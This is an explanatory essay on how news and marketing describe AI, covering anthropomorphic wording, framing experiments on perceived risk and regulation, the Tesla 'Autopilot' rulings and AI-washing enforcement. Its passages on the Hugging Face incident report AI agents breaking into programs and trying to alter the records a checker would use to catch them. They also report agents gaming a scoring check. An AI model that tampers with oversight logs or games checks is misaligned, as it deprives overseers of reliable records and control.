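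Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who has also worked at Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. *Talking About Large Language Models*, first released in 2022, accepts that people will say a model "knows" or "believes" things, much as they say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. But it warns against forgetting that a bare model generates likely continuations of text. Shanahan and two colleagues later suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, so that words like "angry" or "afraid" describe the character rather than the system producing it. He thought a system playing a character bent on survival could still do real damage if it can send emails or move money.

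His approach would have solved some of Patel's problems. The agents did write "OH MY GOD!" when they found the message board, and one labelled its own message "Excitement". If Patel had written that the agents' messages read like those of excited people, he would have kept the striking fact and left open whether they felt anything. "Collective" needs less care because the agents used the word for themselves. "Civilization" was Patel's word, and it implies institutions and generations, which a message board lasting a few days did not have.

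### Three verbs

How much a human-like word informs readers depends on the word and on what would replace it, as "hallucinate", "deceive" and "want" illustrate.

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, usually because of illness or a drug. Readers who apply this meaning to a chatbot may infer that it normally perceives the truth and occasionally fails to. Bender and Inie object that a model perceives nothing and produces its true and false sentences in the same way. That is a good reason to drop "hallucinate", but their substitute, "undesirable output", is too broad, because it also covers insults and working instructions for making a poison. If a chatbot gives a lawyer court cases that do not exist, a writer can tell readers what they need to know by saying that "the chatbot produced invented cases".

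When a report says that an AI system "deceived" people, many readers will infer that the system knew the truth, felt malice and formed a plan. The evidence from the Hugging Face incident does not establish malice. But saying that the system "produced inaccurate records" makes the event sound accidental, when the agents tried to alter records that a checker might use to catch them. Supervisors need to know that the falsehoods were aimed at the checking itself, because they should then stop relying on logs the agents can change, rather than just read them more carefully as they would for ordinary errors. Biologists say that some orchids deceive bees by resembling a female bee, without implying that the flowers are malicious. Journalists can use "deceive" in that sense if they explain who would have been misled and how. When a shop's chatbot gives the wrong refund terms, there is no such pattern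 of deception, and "lied" adds a claim without evidence.

"Want" is the hardest word to replace. Readers may take it to mean a felt desire, limited as human desires are by boredom, fear and a sense of proportion. Bender and Inie propose "success condition" instead of "goal", but that term would have hidden the most important fact in the Hugging Face case. The testers' success condition was to break into each program by the prescribed route, and the scorer's actual condition was a correct code, but the agents worked towards an answer that would satisfy a cheating check that did not exist. "Success condition" describes what people specified, so a writer who has only that term cannot easily say that a system is pursuing something else, which is what people who worry about AI safety fear. "The agents were trying to pass" conveys that pursuit and implies feeling less strongly than "wanted" or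 Seth's other example, "desperately wanted".

### Advice to journalists

In September 2026 the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". According to Columbia Journalism Review, it told them instead to describe a system's function and performance, name its makers and identify the people it might affect. Navaroli, the magazine's columnist, suggests that journalists consult colleagues trained in statistics or computing, and critics of human-like wording such as Bender and the artist Eryk Salvaggio. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an op-ed for the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, Chad Davis also warns that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threat they pose.

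Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, want investigators to be as careful as reporters. They worry that officials who study the agents' behaviour instead of management's decisions will end up building OpenAI's defence for it. That is a fair warning about an inquiry that examines only the agents. But investigators who want to show that a company should have foreseen an attack must also show what its earlier models had done, which means describing the models' behaviour, in whatever words they choose.

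Rules against mental verbs would leave much alarming coverage unchanged. *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (Newport, 2026) collects phrases from the first reports. The Hill's "went rogue" would probably go against the new advice. The Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" would not, and neither would an Associated Press joke about James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, having warned us. None of these phrases describes a machine as thinking, feeling, wanting or understanding.

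Even people who advise plain language about AI find it hard to use. Navaroli compared the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password with good pattern-recognition and "a ton of motivation". She meant to make the "rogue" stories look silly, but she did so by likening the agents to a motivated person. She also repeated her earlier description of chatbots as "autocomplete machines", which would leave readers wondering how such machines broke into a company.

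Nobody appears to have tested any of this guidance on readers, for example by measuring whether it improves their understanding of a system or changes whom they blame. The closest experiments provide limited support for it. Replacing human-like verbs with plain ones barely changed people's views of AI, and some readers of Inie's plain product descriptions did not realise that the products used AI.

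Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that people keep describing AI systems as having minds, even when they know better, because for most of human history only living beings could hold a fluent conversation. She predicts that people will respond to the signals a system gives off whatever they believe about it, and concludes that companies should redesign chatbots rather than try to educate users. This is still a hypothesis. If she is right, banning "thinks" from newspapers will do little for readers who regularly talk to a chatbot that says "I think".

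The Associated Press's advice to include facts, such as who built a system and how often it fails, is more likely to help readers than its advice to avoid certain verbs. Those facts give readers something new to reason with, and experiments so far have found larger effects from new content than from new wording.

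## How hopeful and alarming claims change perceived risk and support for regulation

Hopeful and alarming stories about AI usually work as emphasis frames, which stress some facts over others, as Hou and colleagues' packet of warnings did. Critics of hype fear that alarming stories will lead readers to demand the wrong laws and that hopeful ones will lead them to want none. In experiments, alarming stories raise support for regulation, but much less than they change beliefs about AI.

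### How people judge unfamiliar risks

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the pattern in the answers. Dread was high for hazards people thought uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, and unfamiliarity was high for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to cause harm. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk followed annual deaths much more closely than the public's did.

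Slovic and others later argued that people also rely on their general feeling about a technology. The more they like it, the more useful and less risky they tend to think it is. A claim about benefits can therefore lower the risk people see without mentioning risk.

### One-sided articles about AI

In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 American adults read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing else. Some of the others also read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the rest read a 405-word article about the dangers AI posed in the same areas.

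On scales from 1 to 7, the hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points and the alarming article lowered them by 0.80. The alarming article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The hopeful article raised support for development by 0.24 but had no detectable effect on support for regulation. The published results give the same two figures, 0.24 and 0.67, for another question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

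People who read about the dangers of AI also had less faith in science's ability to overcome problems, and agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not apply this rule to people who had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read, which weakens these comparisons a little.

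A single sentence has much less effect on opinion. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an American experiment from 2021 in which 58% of people who read no argument supported developing AI. Support was 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested claims about AI and energy use on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if governments also adopted energy-saving policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. A control group read neither text.

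People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. The hopeful text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the alarming text lowered it by 29.4. Whether the text credited a scientist or a news outlet made almost no difference.

Opinions about policy changed less. The alarming text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points. The hopeful text lowered it by 4.2 points, though that drop could be due to chance. But the hopeful text raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because the text was about energy savings in buildings.

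Two of the results seem to reflect the general feeling Slovic describes. People who read about AI's electricity use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. People who read about energy-saving buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, though a chatbot doesn't make buildings more efficient. As Brodeur and colleagues suggest, people seem to treat very different technologies as one thing called "AI".

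### Trust and fear

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) found that news of AI breakthroughs inspired less trust than other scientific news, which suggests that hype does not dazzle the public. In a randomised trial in March and April 2024, 1,491 members of a panel representative of American adults read three short passages, one each about language, medicine and dating, that described either advances in AI or advances that did not involve AI.

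Trust was lower for the AI advance in all three areas. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. But the passages differed in more than whether AI was involved. In the dating pair, people read either about chatbots such as Replika, which offer digital relationships, or about the brain chemistry of romantic love. People could easily trust a finding about brain chemistry more than a commercial chatbot without distrusting AI in particular. The cancer passages were better matched, since both described possible medical advances, and the gap between them was the smallest.

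Nikolova and Angrisani estimated how much of the gap in trust was explained by fear, excitement, understanding and a sense that the advance would benefit humanity. Of the share these four factors explained, fear accounted for about 35% in language but only 8% in medicine, where a lack of excitement mattered most. The trial randomly assigned the passages but not the feelings, so these percentages rest on correlations.

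An experiment reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) tested how 862 German adults responded to a news article in August 2025. The article covered a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. It was either hopeful, stressing progress, or alarming, stressing risk, and it described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm and empathetic), machine-like terms (precise and objective), or neither. The table shows how much each group's average trust, on a seven-point scale, differed from that of readers who saw the alarming article with neither description. The figures are derived from the effects reported in the paper.

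| Description of the chatbot | Article about risk | Article about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

A hopeful article raised trust by almost half a point, and so did a machine-like description in an article about risk. Combining the two raised trust no further. Human-like wording had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This slightly supports critics who expect human-like wording to win people's trust, but they would have to explain why machine-like wording had a larger effect. Machine-like words such as "precise" and "objective" are claims about quality, which readers of an article on medical advice have good reason to care about.

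In a second experiment, another 868 people read a hopeful or alarming article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about devices that connect brains to computers. The article's tone had no detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot. The alarming article made people more fearful, and more fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly less, but this indirect effect lowered trust by only about 0.05 points. In both experiments, people's existing attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and experience with it mattered far more.

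### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Alarm could also distort judgment by focusing people on the wrong danger. Many critics say that predictions of human extinction draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They ran the first and third in the United States, and the second in both the United States and Britain.

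Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about extinction and similar catastrophes, another's were about present harms, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content more than in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

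The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought present harms were more likely.

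The second experiment weakly suggested that headlines about extinction from AI distract people from its present harms. People who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment, which was larger, found a small and insignificant rise of 0.11. Overall, there is good evidence that a few headlines do not reliably distract people.

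A survey participant can rate both the long-term and the present risks of AI eight out of ten, but a regulator with one team of inspectors has to choose where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like descriptions, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which don't show what happens to funding, expertise and officials' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

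Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to alarm people. On Slovic's account, extinction should rank near the top for dread, but participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated its potential impact about the same as that of present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth and see nothing of their own lives in extinction stories. They also tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of jobs, relationships and mental health raises more concern. They were looking for messages that would mobilise the public, so they had a practical stake in which ones worked. Still, their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about nearby dangers.

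### From worry to support for regulation

Worry about AI and support for regulating it look very strongly linked in surveys. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults chosen to match the census. They measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause extinction, and whether robots or AI might harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They also asked about slowing AI development and banning some kinds of advanced AI.

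Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans. After controlling for age, sex, income, politics, exposure to AI and several kinds of trust, a person whose perceived risk was one standard deviation above average still scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher on support for bans. People with more trust in AI companies supported a slowdown less, and people with more trust in government supported both policies more once the other kinds of trust were held constant.

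These are correlations from a single survey, so they cannot show that worry causes support for regulation. Distrust of big technology companies may lead people both to see AI as dangerous and to want it restricted. People who already favour regulation may also look for dangers that justify it. The strength of the link also depends on the questions asked. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.31 in Germany between negative attitudes to AI and wanting stricter government regulation of it.

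The experiments give a better idea of how much a change in belief affects opinions on policy. The table shows the changes in belief and policy opinion from the two experiments that measured both, as percentages of each answer scale's full range.

| Text | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, alarming article | 13% worse | 3.5% more |
| May 2024, hopeful article | 7% better | None detected |
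| Brodeur and colleagues, alarming text | 15% worse | 2.7% more |
| Brodeur and colleagues, hopeful text | 10% better | 2.1% less (could be chance) |

After people read the alarming texts, their support for regulation rose by between a fifth and a quarter as much as their beliefs changed. From the survey by Bullock and colleagues, one would expect about half, since each extra point of perceived risk went with roughly 0.5 to 0.6 extra points of support for a slowdown or a ban. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and a text may change opinions about policy without changing the measured belief. A long-held worry may also affect people's politics more than a new one. But if the link in the survey were entirely causal, the alarming texts should probably have raised support more.

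The changes may be small partly because many people already support regulation and keep that view after reading a hopeful article. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that citizens strongly support regulating AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review mainly of American and European surveys, found general support for careful management of AI but low to middling trust in companies or governments to do it well.

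Dreksler and colleagues also warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers phrase their questions, and the 2023 survey is an example. Respondents rated the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" at 4.90 out of 7 on average. They rated the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support" at 3.40, which implies an average support of 4.60 when the scale is reversed. This gap of 0.30 is larger than the 0.21 increase in support for regulation caused by the alarming article of May 2024.

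### Is alarm a kind of advertising?

Some critics think that alarming claims about a technology help the companies being criticized. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and presents them as dangers. A critic who warns that targeted advertising can control people's minds, for example, repeats the advertising industry's sales pitch. Likewise, a warning that AI could destroy humanity implies that AI is, or soon will be, immensely powerful, which is what an AI company would like its investors to believe.

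The experiments partly support the idea that alarming claims advertise AI. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable, at least of causing catastrophe. But an advertisement should also make people want the product. The alarming article from May 2024 lowered support for developing AI and raised support for regulating it, and Brodeur and colleagues' alarming text lowered people's expected use of chatbots by 9.3 points on a 200-point scale. That text was about electricity rather than how powerful AI is, so it only partly tests the idea. Alarm seems to be poor advertising to ordinary readers. Investors may react differently, but none of these experiments tested them.

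*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried. The analysis concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract attention from present harms. That would be a complaint about lobbying, though, and would hold whether or not they also talked about extinction.

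Many people who warn of catastrophe from AI have no AI product to sell. Company chief executives signed the May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but so did leading scientists. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before speaking out. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers a *Nature* editorial that called such talk fearmongering. It argues that people can care about both present and future risks, and that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Academics can gain grants and attention by raising the alarm, but they do not profit from selling the systems they criticise.

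A sincere warning can also be criti-hype, because critics are accused of accepting a claim without evidence, not of insincerity. Recorded incidents therefore answer the charge better than good motives do. When *Nature* published its editorial in 2023, warnings that AI systems would slip out of their makers' control were mostly forecasts. The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents in California's suit against OpenAI are strong evidence that companies can lose control of agents during testing. They are much weaker evidence for a forecast of extinction, which depends on further steps that no incident has tested.

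### How long the effects last, and whether beliefs improve

None of these papers reports questioning the same people again days or weeks later. Participants read something and answered questions in the same sitting, which took about four minutes in Nikolova and Angrisani's trial. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments over more than four months, but they barred people from taking part twice, so they could not follow anyone over time. Brodeur and colleagues leave the question of how long their effects last to future research. The only hint that effects fade is that Silva Luna and colleagues' participants trusted the chatbot about equally after reading a hopeful or an alarming article. This is weak evidence because the article and the chatbot dealt with different subjects.

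These experiments also did not show people both hopeful and alarming claims. A newspaper reader who sees both in the same week may end up with views close to the ones they started with.

It is harder to judge whether the texts made people's beliefs more accurate, because most of the questions have no agreed answer. A 5% chance of catastrophe, for instance, does not correspond to any particular rating from 1 to 10. In the environmental experiment, however, at least one text must have moved the average rating further from the right one. The control group's average was 8.5, the hopeful text moved it to about 29, and the alarming text moved it to about −21. The hopeful text made the average more accurate only if the right rating is above about 19, halfway between 8.5 and 29, and the alarming text did so only if the right rating is below about −6. If AI's overall effect on the environment is close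 to neutral, both texts made the average less accurate. Each text reported published estimates, but only those on one side of the question.

People who read either text also rated themselves about 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. That may be an improvement if they had not realised before how complicated the subject was.

Hemesath and Tepe's experiments are unusual because their questions had correct answers. Hemesath and Tepe showed 4,156 German adults small tables of invented results and asked which of two methods had performed better. In one table, 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with parking permits handled by clerks, while 202 were satisfied and 41 dissatisfied with permits handled by AI. The AI did better, with 83% satisfied against 78%, but more people in total were satisfied with the clerks. Other participants saw the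 same figures with the labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", or with the results swapped so that the clerks did better.

When the labels mentioned AI, people's attitudes to AI affected how well they read the table. In the parking example, compared with people who saw neutral labels, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer if their attitudes strongly favoured it, and more than 20 points less likely if their attitudes strongly opposed it. The pattern was similar for self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome results still made people less accurate, but welcome ones did not make them more accurate. Attitudes made no such difference when the labels were neutral, so poor arithmetic cannot explain the errors. Prior values also affected how people responded to information about nanotechnology.

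## Product names and advertising claims that regulators have acted on

Beliefs about driver-assistance systems are easier to check than most beliefs about AI, because whether a car needs a driver watching the road is a matter of fact. A driver who gets this wrong can kill somebody. Tesla sold such systems for years as "Autopilot", a name introduced in 2014, and "Full Self-Driving Capability", added in 2016. Researchers have measured what drivers take "Autopilot" to mean, and California regulators have ruled on both names.

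### What drivers think "Autopilot" allows

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale up to Level 5. Both Tesla products are Level 2, which means the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The system monitors the road by itself only at Level 3 and above.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers named two of five Level 2 systems, picked at random, without giving the make of car, and asked each driver whether various behaviours would be safe while the system was on. The five names were "Autopilot", Cadillac's "Super Cruise", Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist", BMW's "Driving Assistant Plus" and "Traffic Jam Assist", which Audi and Acura used. Drivers were more likely to think each behaviour safe when asked about "Autopilot" than when asked about any other name.

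Teoh works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* says the name "Autopilot" signals to drivers that they can look away and think about other things. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. About 800 people judged each name, so a 15-point gap is roughly six times the typical sampling error.

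Nearly half of the people asked about Tesla's "Autopilot" thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, although Tesla told drivers to keep them on. Fewer people thought this was safe with Cadillac's "Super Cruise", which did allow hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways.

The survey has the same weakness as Langer and colleagues' experiments on names, because the drivers had little information except the name. Few had driven a car with such a system. "Autopilot" was also the most famous of the five names, so some people may have been recalling news stories about Tesla rather than interpreting the word. Buyers learn more than a name, and drivers told Teoh that they would consult various sources before using a system.

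In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study by the AAA Foundation, a road-safety charity, researchers briefly trained 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C. area who had never driven a Level 2 car. Both groups learned about the same real system under an invented name. One group's training called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do, while the other's called it "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits. Many of the resulting differences in understanding and confidence persisted after people had driven the car, and some grew.

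Chen and colleagues found the opposite with an imaginary chatbot. This is perhaps because the chatbot's contradictions were easy to notice, whereas a driver-assistance system may work perfectly for an hour without revealing the situations it cannot handle. The AAA researchers changed the name and the training together, so their result does not isolate the effect of the name.

### From belief to behaviour to crashes

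People's behavior in a car may differ from what they say is safe. In 2022 IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, and 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. "Super Cruise" had not stood out in Teoh's survey of names, so for people who own the cars, being allowed to let go of the wheel may matter more than the system's name.

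In 2021, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured behaviour directly instead of relying on a survey. They recorded where Tesla drivers looked before and after 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked at the road less while the system was on than after they had taken over. But every driver was using a system called Autopilot, so the study cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of having a car that steers itself.

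Crashes are even harder to link to a product name. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, finished an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part, and warned that the name might lead people to overestimate the system. The warning was an expert judgment about a likely cause, because NHTSA had no comparison group of identical cars with a more modest name.

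Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* describes a second federal investigation, which began in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million Teslas and 58 incidents linked to Full Self-Driving, including 14 crashes. Some of the incidents involved cars running red lights, which is a fault in the software as well as a failure of supervision. Tesla withdrew the Autopilot name in the United States and Canada in January 2026, but it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product at the same time, so any change in crashes afterward could have come from either.

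In August 2025, a jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and returned a $243 million verdict against the company. It assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. The car-news site Electrek treats the verdict as proof that Tesla misled drivers, but the jury also considered the system's design, so it is unclear from the verdict how much the name Autopilot contributed.

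### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies that make and sell cars, and state law forbids those companies to advertise with untrue or misleading statements. The DMV therefore didn't need to prove that Tesla's product names caused crashes. It began investigating Tesla in 2021. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), the complaint against Tesla's dealer licence, is dated July 2022, although the department's later press releases give November 2023 as the filing date.

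The complaint objected to the two product names on Tesla's website, the claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", and a passage in which the owner gets in, says where to go and later steps out while the car parks itself. The DMV argued that Tesla was claiming its cars could drive themselves, which they could not. Tesla had published a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision", but the DMV replied that a disclaimer contradicting the main claim is itself misleading and does not cure the violation.

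Tesla argued that the DMV had acted too late. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), the company said it had relied on the department's "implicit approval", since the DMV had known about both names for years and done nothing. Tesla also claimed a right to free speech. American courts give advertising some constitutional protection, but not when it is misleading, so this defence could succeed only if the DMV's main allegation failed.

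In June 2024 Tesla asked for dismissal of the California DMV's false advertising case. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's lawyers said that "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge hearing the case, refused to end it before the DMV had presented its evidence.

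The five-day hearing took place in July 2025, and the judge issued a proposed decision on 20 November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* is openly hostile to Tesla, but it quotes the decision and reports the judge's answers to the company's main arguments.

| Wording | Tesla's position | Judge's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | Aircraft autopilots need a pilot too | Not plainly false, but ambiguous in a way that misleads |
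| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | No reasonable person would take it literally | "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual" |
| Trips with "no action required" | A statement about the future | A claim about the present, because it used the present tense |

The judge concluded that a reasonable car buyer could think a car with "Autopilot" did not need constant attention. Tesla's point about aircraft is correct, and a pilot might well understand the name as the company says it intended. But using a word with an accurate technical meaning can still break the law if ordinary buyers are likely to take it another way. Mitchell had the same worry about the word "thought".

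The judge looked at surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing, but she wrote that the DMV's authority does not depend on evidence that an advertisement "actually has deceived or harmed any person", according to flyingpenguin's *Tesla Confesses to DMV That Autopilot is a Lie*, a blog post attacking the company. Such a rule lets an agency try to prevent crashes instead of waiting for proof of harm.

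Electrek reports that even the poll Tesla commissioned for its defence found that about a third of buyers, judging from the systems' names, were at least partly confused about what the systems could do. A third of buyers is a great many drivers, so a regulator has good reason to be concerned, though Tesla could fairly reply that most buyers were not confused.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. She refused to order repayments to customers because the case had not established how much money anyone had lost. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department had adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. The department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend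 the dealer licence. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. By then Tesla had already sued the department, arguing in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, Tesla also wants to regain the right to use both names.

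The investigation began after "Autopilot" had been in use for seven years, and Tesla's marketing changed more than four years later. Tesla paid no fine. The remedy let it keep the name "Full Self-Driving" with "(Supervised)" added, although "Full Self-Driving" suggests that drivers need not supervise the car. The judge's finding was about the older name without "(Supervised)", and nobody seems to have published a test of what drivers think the new name means.

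### Buyers and investors face a harder test

Private buyers have had less success with much the same complaint. In August 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed thousands of Californians to sue Tesla together over its statement that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving (FindLaw, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*). An appeals court overturned her order on 16 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before paying.

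The appeal judges did not decide whether Tesla's statement was true, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to clarify what people suing as a group must show. The DMV could object to a statement because it was on Tesla's website, but the buyers must connect it to the people who bought cars.

Investors who accused Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of overstating how safe the technology was failed for a different reason. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) quotes the judges' view that Musk's statements, "fairly considered", meant only that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it. Tesla had also stated that the system needed a fully attentive driver, which helped to narrow the meaning of Musk's words.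 In the California case, a disclaimer was not enough to make up for a misleading name.

European regulators got Tesla to change a product name without proving deception. Carmakers need approval before they can offer such systems in Europe, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla was backing away from the "Full Self-Driving" brand in October to help secure that approval.

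### AI washing

The Tesla dispute was about how much the cars' driver-assistance software could do, but some other companies have claimed to use AI that did not exist. Regulators call false or inflated claims about the AI in a product or company "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the term for false claims about helping the environment.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first two such cases against investment advisers in March 2024. One was against Delphia, a Toronto firm that said its AI used personal data shared by clients, including social media and bank account information, to predict which companies were about to do well. The SEC found that between 2019 and 2023 the firm had claimed abilities it did not have. Delphia told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data in this way, but it kept making misleading claims afterward. It paid $225,000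 to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC only had to check whether Delphia fed clients' data into an investment algorithm, which it could learn from the firm's records and staff. It did not have to decide how intelligent the software was or whether "predict" was too human a verb.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced five cases in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and said that customers could use it to sue for assault without a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal services. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a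 real lawyer unless it has evidence.

That last condition reflects the general rule in American advertising law that a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In effect, the rule forbids hype in advertisements. An advertiser can break the rule even if its claim later turns out to be true.

DoNotPay's term "robot lawyer" is also a human-like description, and the FTC acted on it because it implied a certain quality of service. A claim that the chatbot "cares about justice" would have been more human-like but harder to punish, because no test could show whether it was true.

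Federal enforcement continued after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. That April, the FTC took action against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool scored 53% on general writing. Also that month, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when overseas workers were completing them by hand.

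In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a company targeted in one of the five Operation AI Comply cases, after the White House told the agency to review orders that might burden AI development. Rytr's software could write fake customer reviews, and the complaint concerned what customers might do with the tool, not false claims about its abilities. By the start of 2026, federal agencies were therefore less willing to treat a tool's possible misuse as deception, but still prepared to punish sellers who lie about what their AI does.

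### Claims that these laws do not reach

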